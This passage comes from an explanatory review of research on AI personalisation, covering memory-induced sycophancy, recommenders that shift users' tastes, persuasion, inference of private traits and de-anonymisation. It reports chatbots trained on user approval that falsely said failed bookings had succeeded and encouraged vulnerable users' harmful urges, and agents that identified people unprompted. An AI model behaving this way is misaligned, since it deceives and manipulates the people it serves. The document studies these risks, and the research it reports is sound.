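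Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a memory profile of a student raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points respectively, but did not significantly change the rate for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

The instruction to personalise that came with the profiles may explain much of the increase, since the students' raw conversations had a far smaller effect on the first three models. Long inputs can also raise the rate by themselves. Unrelated conversations with no information about any user raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. The dilemmas were not the students' own, so the experiment can't show whether a model would excuse something a student had done.

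When Xiang and colleagues added a memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced such errors partly to how systems extract memories. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception to an assistant. They then asked a model a related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from the correct answer to the one matching the user's misconception.

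| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Giving the model the whole conversation did little harm, probably because it included the assistant's side. Memory systems tend to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the model adopted the user's moral view about as often when the assistant had challenged it (42.1%) as when the assistant had supported it (43.7%). If the user accepted the challenge, the rate fell to 6.9%. Zep retained more of the assistant's side, and with Zep a challenge lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

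The effect on scientific and medical questions was much smaller. A model may use a remembered moral view as a hint about how the user wants a question answered, and that hint is less relevant when the question has a factual answer.

### What the remedies cost

**Relevance checks.** Software can prompt a model to discard irrelevant memories before it answers. Hu, Long and colleagues tested several versions of this, along with methods that condense the memories. The more effective ones improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but often reduced the assistant's recall of facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods preserved recall but improved scores by at most 6.7%. A filter also can't rely on similarity alone, because a memory about basketball can resemble a question about a friend's sports injury and still be irrelevant to it.

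**Better records.** Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, and measured recall with a separate set of multiple-choice questions about long conversations.

| Version | Adopted the user's mistaken moral view | Recall questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Also extracts from the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
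| Summaries instead of separate facts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two changes reduced sycophancy without reducing recall, so an assistant can make use of memory without agreeing with the user this much. But neither change is ready for general use. The version that included the assistant's replies often recorded the user's mistake and the assistant's correction as a single, contradictory opinion held by the user. The summaries had no way to replace old information, so contradictions would build up over time.

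*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to the user is one case of a more general and useful ability to revise an answer in response to new information. Training a model to be less sycophantic could therefore make it less responsive to everything in its input, including accurate memories.

The software could set expiry dates on memories, so that one about a holiday lapses when the holiday ends. This would address the stale interests in PersonaMem-v3, but a fixed limit for every memory would discard a lot of useful information. Among the 1,554 sustained patterns of interest that Jiang and colleagues examined, 77% kept recurring and only 13% faded. Their data cover just 30 days per user, which is too short to show whether a memory should last six months or six years. The software would also have to identify which interests are temporary, which it failed to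 do when it stored the vegetarian recipe as a trait.

People in the study of uncertain preferences welcomed questions when a preference was unclear, but only 4.4% chose a reply that asked about an established one. Models did not learn this distinction well from prompts. Worked examples raised the share of suitable replies by 4.7 percentage points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, because they made the models more cautious in general.

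Models seem to ask new users too few questions. In Li, Bose and colleagues' *PrefDisco* (2025), 21 models could question a simulated user for up to five turns before explaining a problem. They asked only 1.42 questions on average, and 29% of their attempts to personalise matched the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. Personalising also reduced their accuracy on mathematical problems by 3.5%.

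Training worked better than prompting. Dey and colleagues rewarded four small models for choosing approaches that people preferred in each state. This raised the share of suitable replies from 48.0% before training to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% for a more conventional reward. The simulated users still accepted only 48% of the replies.

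## Can personalisation change what people want and weaken their control?

A system trained to maximise long-run engagement can serve the tastes a person already has, or it can move the person towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If changing people's tastes raises engagement, the system may learn to change them even if nobody intended it to.

### Why changing a taste can pay

Suppose a feed shows a woman 100 videos a week. She watches half the documentaries it shows her and 30% of the celebrity gossip, but a week of nothing but gossip would raise that 30% to 80%. Software that maximises views over one week shows her documentaries, which get 50 views instead of 30. Software that maximises views over two weeks shows her gossip, which gets 30 views in the first week and 80 in the second, for a total of 110 instead of 100. Over ten weeks, gossip would get 750 views and documentaries 500.

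The calculation would be the same if she had been introduced to jazz instead of gossip and were grateful for it, so engagement figures can't show whether a change in preferences is welcome.

Software designed only to predict clicks has a similar incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that it can improve its accuracy by getting better at predicting its users or by making them more predictable. It could make its users more predictable by changing their interests, or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

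Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" when software does not act on it. They tested whether it stays hidden using a small game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. Software trained to maximise only its score in the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the software and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many copies then cooperated, although the scoring had not changed. Engineers could therefore cause a system to act on an incentive to change users just by altering how they tune it.

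In a simulated news service, the second layer made predictions more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. By design, seeing a story in the simulation always increased interest in similar ones, so it can't show that real readers respond this way. Moving each copy between environments to stop it benefiting from its own earlier choices worked in the game but not in the news service.

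### Recommenders that moved simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers programmed partisan users to favour their own side more strongly after seeing articles from the other side, as some studies of social media have found real people do.

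The software spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring a user's views. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side to get clicks. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whose tastes it could not change.

A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, got similar rewards. Polarising people therefore added little engagement, yet the software learned to do it each time the researchers retrained it. This is mildly encouraging, because a company in that position could rule the strategy out and lose little engagement.

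Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how far a recommender moved simulated users from their initial tastes. They compared a recommender that optimised only for the next response with one that planned ahead, and then added a penalty for shifting users' tastes. The table shows how well each recommender's choices suited three sets of tastes, with higher scores meaning a better fit.

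| Tastes used to judge the content | Next response only | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead produced the most engagement, with content that would hardly have appealed to the same users at the start. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%. It did well in the other two rows partly because the researchers trained the software on those same scores. The penalty would also discourage changes that people would welcome, such as a new love of jazz.

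These studies show that the incentive exists and that ordinary training methods can produce systems that act on it. They can't show how often real feeds do so, because the researchers decided how users' tastes would respond. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

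### Which preferences should the system serve?

If a system can change what someone wants, "give people what they want" can mean more than one thing. The table shows the woman from the first example, using her chance of watching a video as a measure of how much she wants it.

| Two-week plan | Judged by her tastes at the time | Judged by her tastes at the start | Judged by her tastes at the end |
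|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gossip | 110 | 60 | 160 |

Her original tastes favour documentaries, but the tastes that the gossip plan creates favour gossip more strongly than engagement does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible goals for a system in this position and find a serious flaw in each.

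| Goal | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Satisfy people's tastes at each moment | Rewards changing those tastes |
| Satisfy the tastes they end up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Satisfy the tastes they started with | Can lock people into old tastes |
| Satisfy the tastes they would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those tastes, and may still influence them badly |
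| Satisfy people's tastes at each moment without affecting how those tastes develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Satisfy people now and ignore the future | Still rewards clickbait |
| Satisfy one set of tastes chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Act only if all the person's possible selves would prefer the result to having no system | May rule out any action |

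Pursuing the third goal can make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

Making software consider only immediate results does not solve the problem either. It would protect the woman in the example, but clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so only software that plans ahead is rewarded for avoiding it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning.

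They also give an everyday example. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any request for junk food, then later tells it to forget that and order a burger. People handle such requests from friends without a general theory of whose wishes count, so the researchers hope that assistants can also handle them acceptably. Unlike most friends, though, the company providing the assistant may earn more when Alice gives in.

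### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users disliked being told about the failure, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel given the weather.

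In another task, users described harmful urges to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their urges, while still giving the other users sensible advice. Average results would hardly reveal this form of personalisation. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training.

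The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it steered more users away from booking, a behaviour that is harder to detect. Language models simulated all the users, and the models trained in the study are now old. The study is good evidence that training on user approval can produce a model that targets a vulnerable minority, but it can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

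### Personalised advice to real people

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment on personalised persuasion. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were similar enough that any order was defensible. Each participant then discussed the choice with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again.

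For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age, income or household. For an independently chosen half of the participants, it matched its writing style to their personality. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies.

| Type of personalisation | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
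| Arguments fitted to the person's circumstances | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Style matched to the person's personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |

Fitting the arguments to the person clearly moved people towards the AI's ranking. The effect of style, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. That difference could still be real, so the result is weak evidence that style has an effect rather than good evidence that it has none.

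Participants noticed the tailored arguments and said they felt more influenced by them, but they still moved towards the AI's ranking. They did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, likeable or trustworthy, so a company that checks for undue influence by asking users how much they trust its assistant could miss it. People who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, partly because they had more room to move, even though they thought its advice less sound.

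The tailored arguments had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in the companies. The study covered one short conversation and did not test whether the new rankings lasted. Some participants may have changed their rankings because the AI helped them see which company suited aims they already had, rather than because their preferences shifted.

Other research on tailored persuasion is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which tailored health leaflets did better at changing behaviour, but also experiments in which AI-written political messages were no more persuasive when tailored to the reader. In larger studies of conversations with AI, the model's training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than personalisation did. An assistant may therefore be able to persuade people with very little information about them.

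### Do real feeds change tastes?

To demonstrate a preference shift, researchers need to assign people to different feeds at random and then measure what they want outside those feeds. The Spotify podcast experiment came close, because personalised recommendations also affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. This suggests that people were not just picking whatever was on offer. But they may have gone looking for shows they had just discovered, and those shows may have suited tastes they already had.

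The seven-week experiment on X, in which the algorithmic feed shifted some political positions, is the best evidence that a feed can change opinions. Some of the feed's lasting influence may come from the accounts it led people to follow, and people can unfollow accounts more easily than they can reverse a change in taste.

The experiments on a copy of YouTube found only limited effects on policy views. Together, these results are evidence against the idea that feeds can be used to change people's opinions at will. They are weaker evidence about changes that take years, or about tastes in entertainment, which people may hold more loosely than political views. The results are also averages, which a severe effect on one person in fifty could leave almost unchanged.

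### Manipulation, nudges and autonomy

Autonomy here means acting on wishes that one would endorse on reflection, with a real ability to act otherwise. Outside influences shape everyone's wishes, so influence alone does not show that a feed has reduced someone's autonomy.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), argue that influence is manipulative when it is hidden and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. This separates manipulation from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, and from coercion, which is hard to miss. Personal data makes manipulation easier because it can reveal when somebody is tired, lonely or short of money.

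The investment study is a difficult case for this account. Participants could see that the AI was using their circumstances, so the technique was not hidden. But they did not know that the researchers had chosen the ranking in advance, and the AI presented it as its own judgement. Disclosing that the AI had to defend that ranking whatever participants said would have been more informative than a label reading "this advice is personalised", which they had already noticed.

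Hidden influence can also be fairly harmless. The steering in Yu and Riedl's adventure stories was hidden, but it appealed to players' own reasons and was meant to increase their enjoyment. Some of the influences people complain about most, such as a feed that never ends, are in plain view. A person can understand how autoplay works and still watch for longer than they meant to.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2017) focuses on how such influence adapts. An ordinary nudge changes how options appear without removing any, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The arrangement is the same for every customer, and anyone can see it. A hypernudge continually adjusts each person's options using data about them, so two people may never face the same choice and can't easily compare what they were shown. Douyin's notifications, which software times separately for each user, fit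 this description.

One objection to Yeung's argument is that adaptation can be constant without being powerful. Douyin's newer notification system increased users' active days by less than 0.3% compared with the old one. However, both systems were adaptive, so that figure does not measure the total effect of adaptation.

The strongest defence of personalisation is that all media shape taste. Newspaper editors, radio DJs and teachers all influence what people come to like, many of them deliberately. Even a chronological feed is biased towards whoever posts most often. A good filter also reduces the attention people spend searching, which can give them more control over their time.

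This defence works against objections to influence in general, but less well against objections to a particular feed, because the benefit depends on what the filter selects for. If a filter saves someone twenty minutes of searching and then keeps them for an extra hour, it has not freed their attention. Editors also want to keep their readers, but they publish the same front page for everyone, so critics and rivals can see what they are doing. Often only the user and the company can see what a personal feed showed, and only the company knows what it was testing.

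### Compulsive use and the EU's findings on addictive design

People can lose control over their use of an app without any change in what they want. In the two-selves model described earlier, a user's considered wishes stay the same, but she keeps watching on impulse. The European Commission has treated this kind of loss of control as a legal issue in preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta under the Digital Services Act.

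The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system. The Commission says that constantly "rewarding" people with new content feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. It accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of such behaviour in its risk assessment, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

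The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards weak because people can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The Commission later made a separate finding on harmful repetition in TikTok's feed.

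On 10 July the Commission made similar allegations about Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that the Commission told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default or risk a fine of up to about $12 billion, or 6% of its global revenue. Meta can respond before any final decision. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) adds that the Commission faulted Meta's efforts to reduce risks to mental health, including children's.

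Infinite scroll and autoplay work the same way for every user. A company could remove both without making its feed less personalised, or keep them in a feed with no personalisation. These features and personalisation probably reinforce each other, because an endless feed is harder to leave when the next video is likely to be good. If a company changed these features and its recommender at the same time, it would be difficult to tell how much of any improvement came from the recommender.

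People can use media heavily without being addicted. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, which it defines by impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm. The classification sets no threshold of hours and has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. Someone who spends three hours a day on videos about their hobby may be content, while someone who spends 40 minutes may have tried repeatedly to stop. The Commission's indicators have the same limitation, since opening an app 50 times a day may be a compulsion or a way to keep in touch with family.

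However, the findings do not depend on a diagnosis, because they concern whether the companies properly assessed and reduced a risk. People can also have trouble controlling their use without being medically addicted. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some Americans to use social media less for a limited period, and found that they continued to use it less after the payments ended. This suggests that use is partly habit. Participants who could set limits on their future screen time also cut their use substantially, which suggests that they had been spending more time than they wanted.

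From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. People would presumably choose the rest anyway. The estimate depends on their model and does not isolate the effect of personalisation. To do that, researchers would have to let people set limits in advance, randomly assign them to a personalised or a generic feed, and compare how often people in each group exceeded their limits.

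## What does an interaction history reveal about a person?

A record of what someone watched, chose or typed can reveal things they never told the system. Software can infer private traits from ordinary behaviour, outsiders can sometimes match an anonymous record to a name, and a company can use a record in ways its users did not expect.

### Inferring traits from ordinary behaviour

The best-known early demonstration used Facebook Likes. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, averaging about 170 each. They made a table of people and Likes, like the table of viewers and programmes in collaborative filtering, and compressed each person's row into at most 100 numbers. A simple statistical model then predicted traits from those numbers.

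| Groups to tell apart | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| African Americans and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| People whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 60% |

The 88% means that the model would score a randomly chosen gay man higher than a randomly chosen straight man 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many people misread such figures as the share of individuals the model labelled correctly.

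Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears. Avoiding explicitly gay pages would therefore have done little to hide a user's orientation. Some clues had no obvious connection to the trait. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. The labels for sexual orientation came from users' own profiles, however, and people who hide their orientation may like different pages.

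A test can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 2% of 10,000 people have a trait, and a test is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. It would flag 180 people who have the trait and 980 who don't.

| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
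| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged people, or 15.5%, have the trait. The test might still be useful to an advertiser, because the trait is almost eight times as common among flagged people as in the whole population, and a wasted advertisement costs little. The other 980 people may only see irrelevant advertisements, but Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten a person's freedom or life in some settings. A stricter test wrongly flags fewer people but misses more who have the trait. If it caught half of those with the trait and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag 198 people, 100 of them correctly.

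### What language models add

Kosinski and colleagues had to train their model on thousands of people whose traits they already knew, but a language model can guess traits without that training. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that is now old, to infer each person's traits from the rest. The table gives F1 scores averaged across groups, where 1 is perfect.

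| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Some of this is unsurprising, since writing in Portuguese is a strong sign that someone in this sample is Brazilian. But the model correctly identified only half of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it took technical questions as a sign that someone was a man, and technical skill or fluent English as a sign that they were American or British. It misidentified about half of the Pakistanis. A woman who writes software in Lahore may therefore keep her real details private but be given a false profile, which she can't correct if she doesn't know it exists.

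Zaman and Garimella also compared chats with search and viewing histories for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT histories were best for inferring age, education and voting preference. YouTube searches were best for religion, and Google searches for gender and income. So a company that holds several of these records can learn more about a person than it could from any one of them.

Evidence on personality is weaker. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained models on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The models beat random guessing in several cases but not all. They did best on extraversion when people discussed relationships or reflected on themselves. Desmarais (2026) reports that accuracy reached 60% at most, which is too low for judging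 an individual but may help somebody choose between versions of a persuasive message.

People can reveal their political views in chats about other subjects. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, a 2026 paper, found that words such as "abortion" and "taxes" made models more confident in their inferences, but so did "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla".

Even the advertisements a person sees can reveal personal traits. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave a language model only the Facebook advertisements that 891 Australians had seen. It identified gender about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and party preference about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but it was hardly better than chance on income. A browser extension with permission to read web pages could collect the same advertisements, so its maker could learn,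 without access to Facebook's data, part of what Facebook's software had inferred.

People may underestimate these risks when they look at their own profiles. In the study of Google's Ad Settings page, Farke and Golla found that participants became less concerned about data collection after seeing their labels, because each one seemed generic. But a typical list had 180 labels, and labels reveal more in combination. Millions of people fit each of "parenting", "night-shift work" and "personal loans", but far fewer fit all three. The visible list may also be incomplete. Rao and colleagues found profiles that displayed only an age range, although companies in the same market also held dates of birth.

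Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, which often contained psychological or personal information. ChatGPT had created most of them without a request from the user.

### Putting names to anonymous histories

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, even if they knew all their ratings.

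This was wrong, because hardly any two people have watched the same set of films. Suppose an attacker knows three fairly obscure films that a colleague has rated, and that one subscriber in 200 has rated each. About 2,400 subscribers have rated the first film. If tastes were independent, about 12 of those would have rated the second, and probably only the colleague would have rated all three. In reality tastes overlap, so more subscribers would match, but knowing the scores and dates of the colleague's ratings narrows the search further.

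Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, used this principle to build an attack. Their software scores every record by how closely its ratings and dates match what the attacker knows, and gives more weight to rarely rated films. It accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second-best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

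An attacker could get such clues from office conversation or a public review site. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked a few dozen users of the film site IMDb against the Netflix data and found very strong matches for two. They present this as a proof of concept, and the sample is too small to show how many subscribers an attacker could have identified this way. A match would link a person's public reviews to all their Netflix ratings, including those for films they had chosen not to mention in public, which might suggest their politics or sexuality.

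The attack took expertise in 2008 and now takes much less. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents plain-language instructions and pools of 1,000 Netflix records. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings, an agent using GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and one using Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. Finding a record among 1,000 is much easier than finding one among the 480,000 in the full Netflix dataset, but better models are now available.

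Search histories are harder to match to people because there is no fixed list of candidates. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories from a set that AOL released in 2006, after removing those in which people had searched for their own names. An agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. This one-in-four rate does not apply to ordinary users, because the researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or divorce.

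Agents may also identify people without being asked to. In an artificial test where the assigned task was harmless analysis, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Telling agents to protect privacy reduced these identifications but also made the agents worse at the task.

### Choices in an interactive film

In *Black Mirror: Bandersnatch*, Netflix's December 2018 film, viewers decide what the main character does, from picking a breakfast cereal to shouting at his father. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask Netflix what data it had kept. According to Vice's *Netflix Has Saved Every Choice You've Ever Made in 'Black Mirror'*, the company sent him a list of every choice he had made, still linked to his account long after he had finished the film. Netflix said it also used combined data on choices to improve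 this kind of storytelling, but did not tell him how long it would keep his data.

Netflix encrypts the data it exchanges with viewers, but encryption does not hide the length of each message. Mitra, Vairam and colleagues (2019), in *White Mirror*, used these lengths to work out viewers' choices. When a question appears, the viewer's browser sends Netflix a short message, and Netflix starts loading the scene for the default answer. If the viewer picks the other answer, the browser sends a second kind of message. Each kind has a recognisable length, so anyone who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider, can tell which answer the viewer gave.

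In a small, preliminary test of ten viewing sessions, the method identified the messages with 96% accuracy. The researchers suggest that Netflix could defeat the attack by splitting or compressing the messages. They also say that choices could reveal a taste for violence or a political leaning, but they did not test this, and viewers may choose what suits the story rather than their own tastes.

### Using conversations to choose advertisements

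On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI features to personalise content and advertising across its apps, as it had announced that autumn (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. A conversation about hiking could lead to videos of mountain trails and advertisements for boots.

MacRumors (2025) reported that people could keep Meta from using their AI conversations for personalisation only by not using the AI, although the change excluded earlier conversations and did not initially apply in the EU or the UK. Meta says it does not use sensitive topics such as health, politics or sexual orientation to target advertisements, but this rule may not cover everything that hints at those topics. For example, questions about maternity clothes and bigger cars are not medical, but together they suggest a pregnancy. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook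 now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* points out that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user, so someone who avoids the AI can still appear in its records.

ChatGPT also shows advertisements, on its Free and Go plans. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, found three options in OpenAI's privacy policy for the EU:

| Option | Data used | Legal basis |
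|---|---|---|
| Personalised advertisements | Account, content, usage and device data, including earlier chats | Consent |
| Generic advertisements | The current chat, location, time of day and type of device | Legitimate interests |
| Free use without advertisements | Not applicable, but with extra restrictions on use | Not specified |

This resolves an apparent conflict between two news reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, says that past chats and memories are not used to choose advertisements, which fits the generic option. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, describes advertisements in Brazil that use a person's history, for adults only. Even under the generic option, somebody who has just asked how to deal with debt could see an advertisement for loans in the same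 conversation.

Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to OpenAI, which checks which ones belong to ChatGPT users. *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) tested this system by placing advertisements. OpenAI says it does not share personal data with advertisers. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI also says it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list, and does not show the advertiser who matched. These rules make it hard to single out one person, but a shop could still advertise to past customers in ChatGPT even if they never mentioned the shop there.

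Conversations can also leak through the tracking tools on a chatbot's website. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, which found that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active even when users rejected cookies. Even a short title, such as "Telling my wife I lost my job", can disclose what a conversation was about.

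### How much personal data does personalisation need?

The most direct way to measure the value of personal data is to stop using it for a random group of users. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace. Without personal data, the homepage recommender concentrated on fewer products and its recommendations suited customers less well. Those customers immediately clicked, browsed and bought less.

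Niche sellers lost more than others. If a shop sells left-handed kitchen tools that appeal to one customer in a thousand, a recommender with no personal data would get more clicks by showing everyone almost any bestseller instead. A strict ban on personal data could therefore favour large sellers, which regulators who also want more competition would not welcome.

However, the experiment probably overstates the long-term loss, because it removed personal data from a system built to rely on it. A redesigned system could make more use of what a person is currently searching for.

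Removing only some data has a smaller effect. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues studied what would happen if Meta could no longer use data from other websites and apps to decide who sees an advertisement. Across more than 70,000 advertisers, the typical cost of gaining a customer would rise by roughly a third, and small advertisers seemed especially affected. These results measure the data's value to advertisers, not to the people it describes.

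The first few pieces of information are usually the most valuable. Predictions from Facebook Likes improved with each extra Like, but by less each time. In the television study described earlier, predictions were clearly worse only for households that watched almost nothing. This suggests companies could often delete most of a long history and still personalise fairly well.

Deletion may protect privacy less than people expect, though, because some traits can also be inferred from little data. When Zaman and Garimella's model correctly identified someone's gender or country, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages, though for age it typically needed 70%.

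### Techniques that limit what companies collect

**On-device processing** keeps the history on the person's phone, where software builds the profile and ranks the content. The main drawback is that a phone can't run the largest models. In Meta's test of interest profiles, the small model, about the size a recent phone can run, had an F1 more than a fifth lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which gives a rough idea of the loss in accuracy. The phone still has to fetch the videos it selects, which reveals much of what the person watches to the server's operator. As the attack on *Bandersnatch* showed, encrypting those requests may not hide them from others.

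**Federated learning** trains a shared model without collecting everybody's history in one place. In a version of collaborative filtering, each phone keeps its owner's vector, receives the programme vectors, calculates how they should change to fit the owner's viewing, and sends back only those changes. *Federated Collaborative Filtering* (Ammad-ud-din et al., 2019) found no loss of accuracy compared with the ordinary method. But the changes can reveal what the owner watched. Suppose the current prediction is 0.5 for two programmes, and the owner has watched the first once and the second never. With the confidence values of 41 and 1 from the earlier example, the phone sends changes in proportion to 41 × (1 − 0.5) = 20.5 for the first and 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5 for the second, so a server that saw this phone's changes could easily tell which programme its owner had watched. Secure aggregation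 prevents this by encrypting the changes so that the server can read only the total from many phones.

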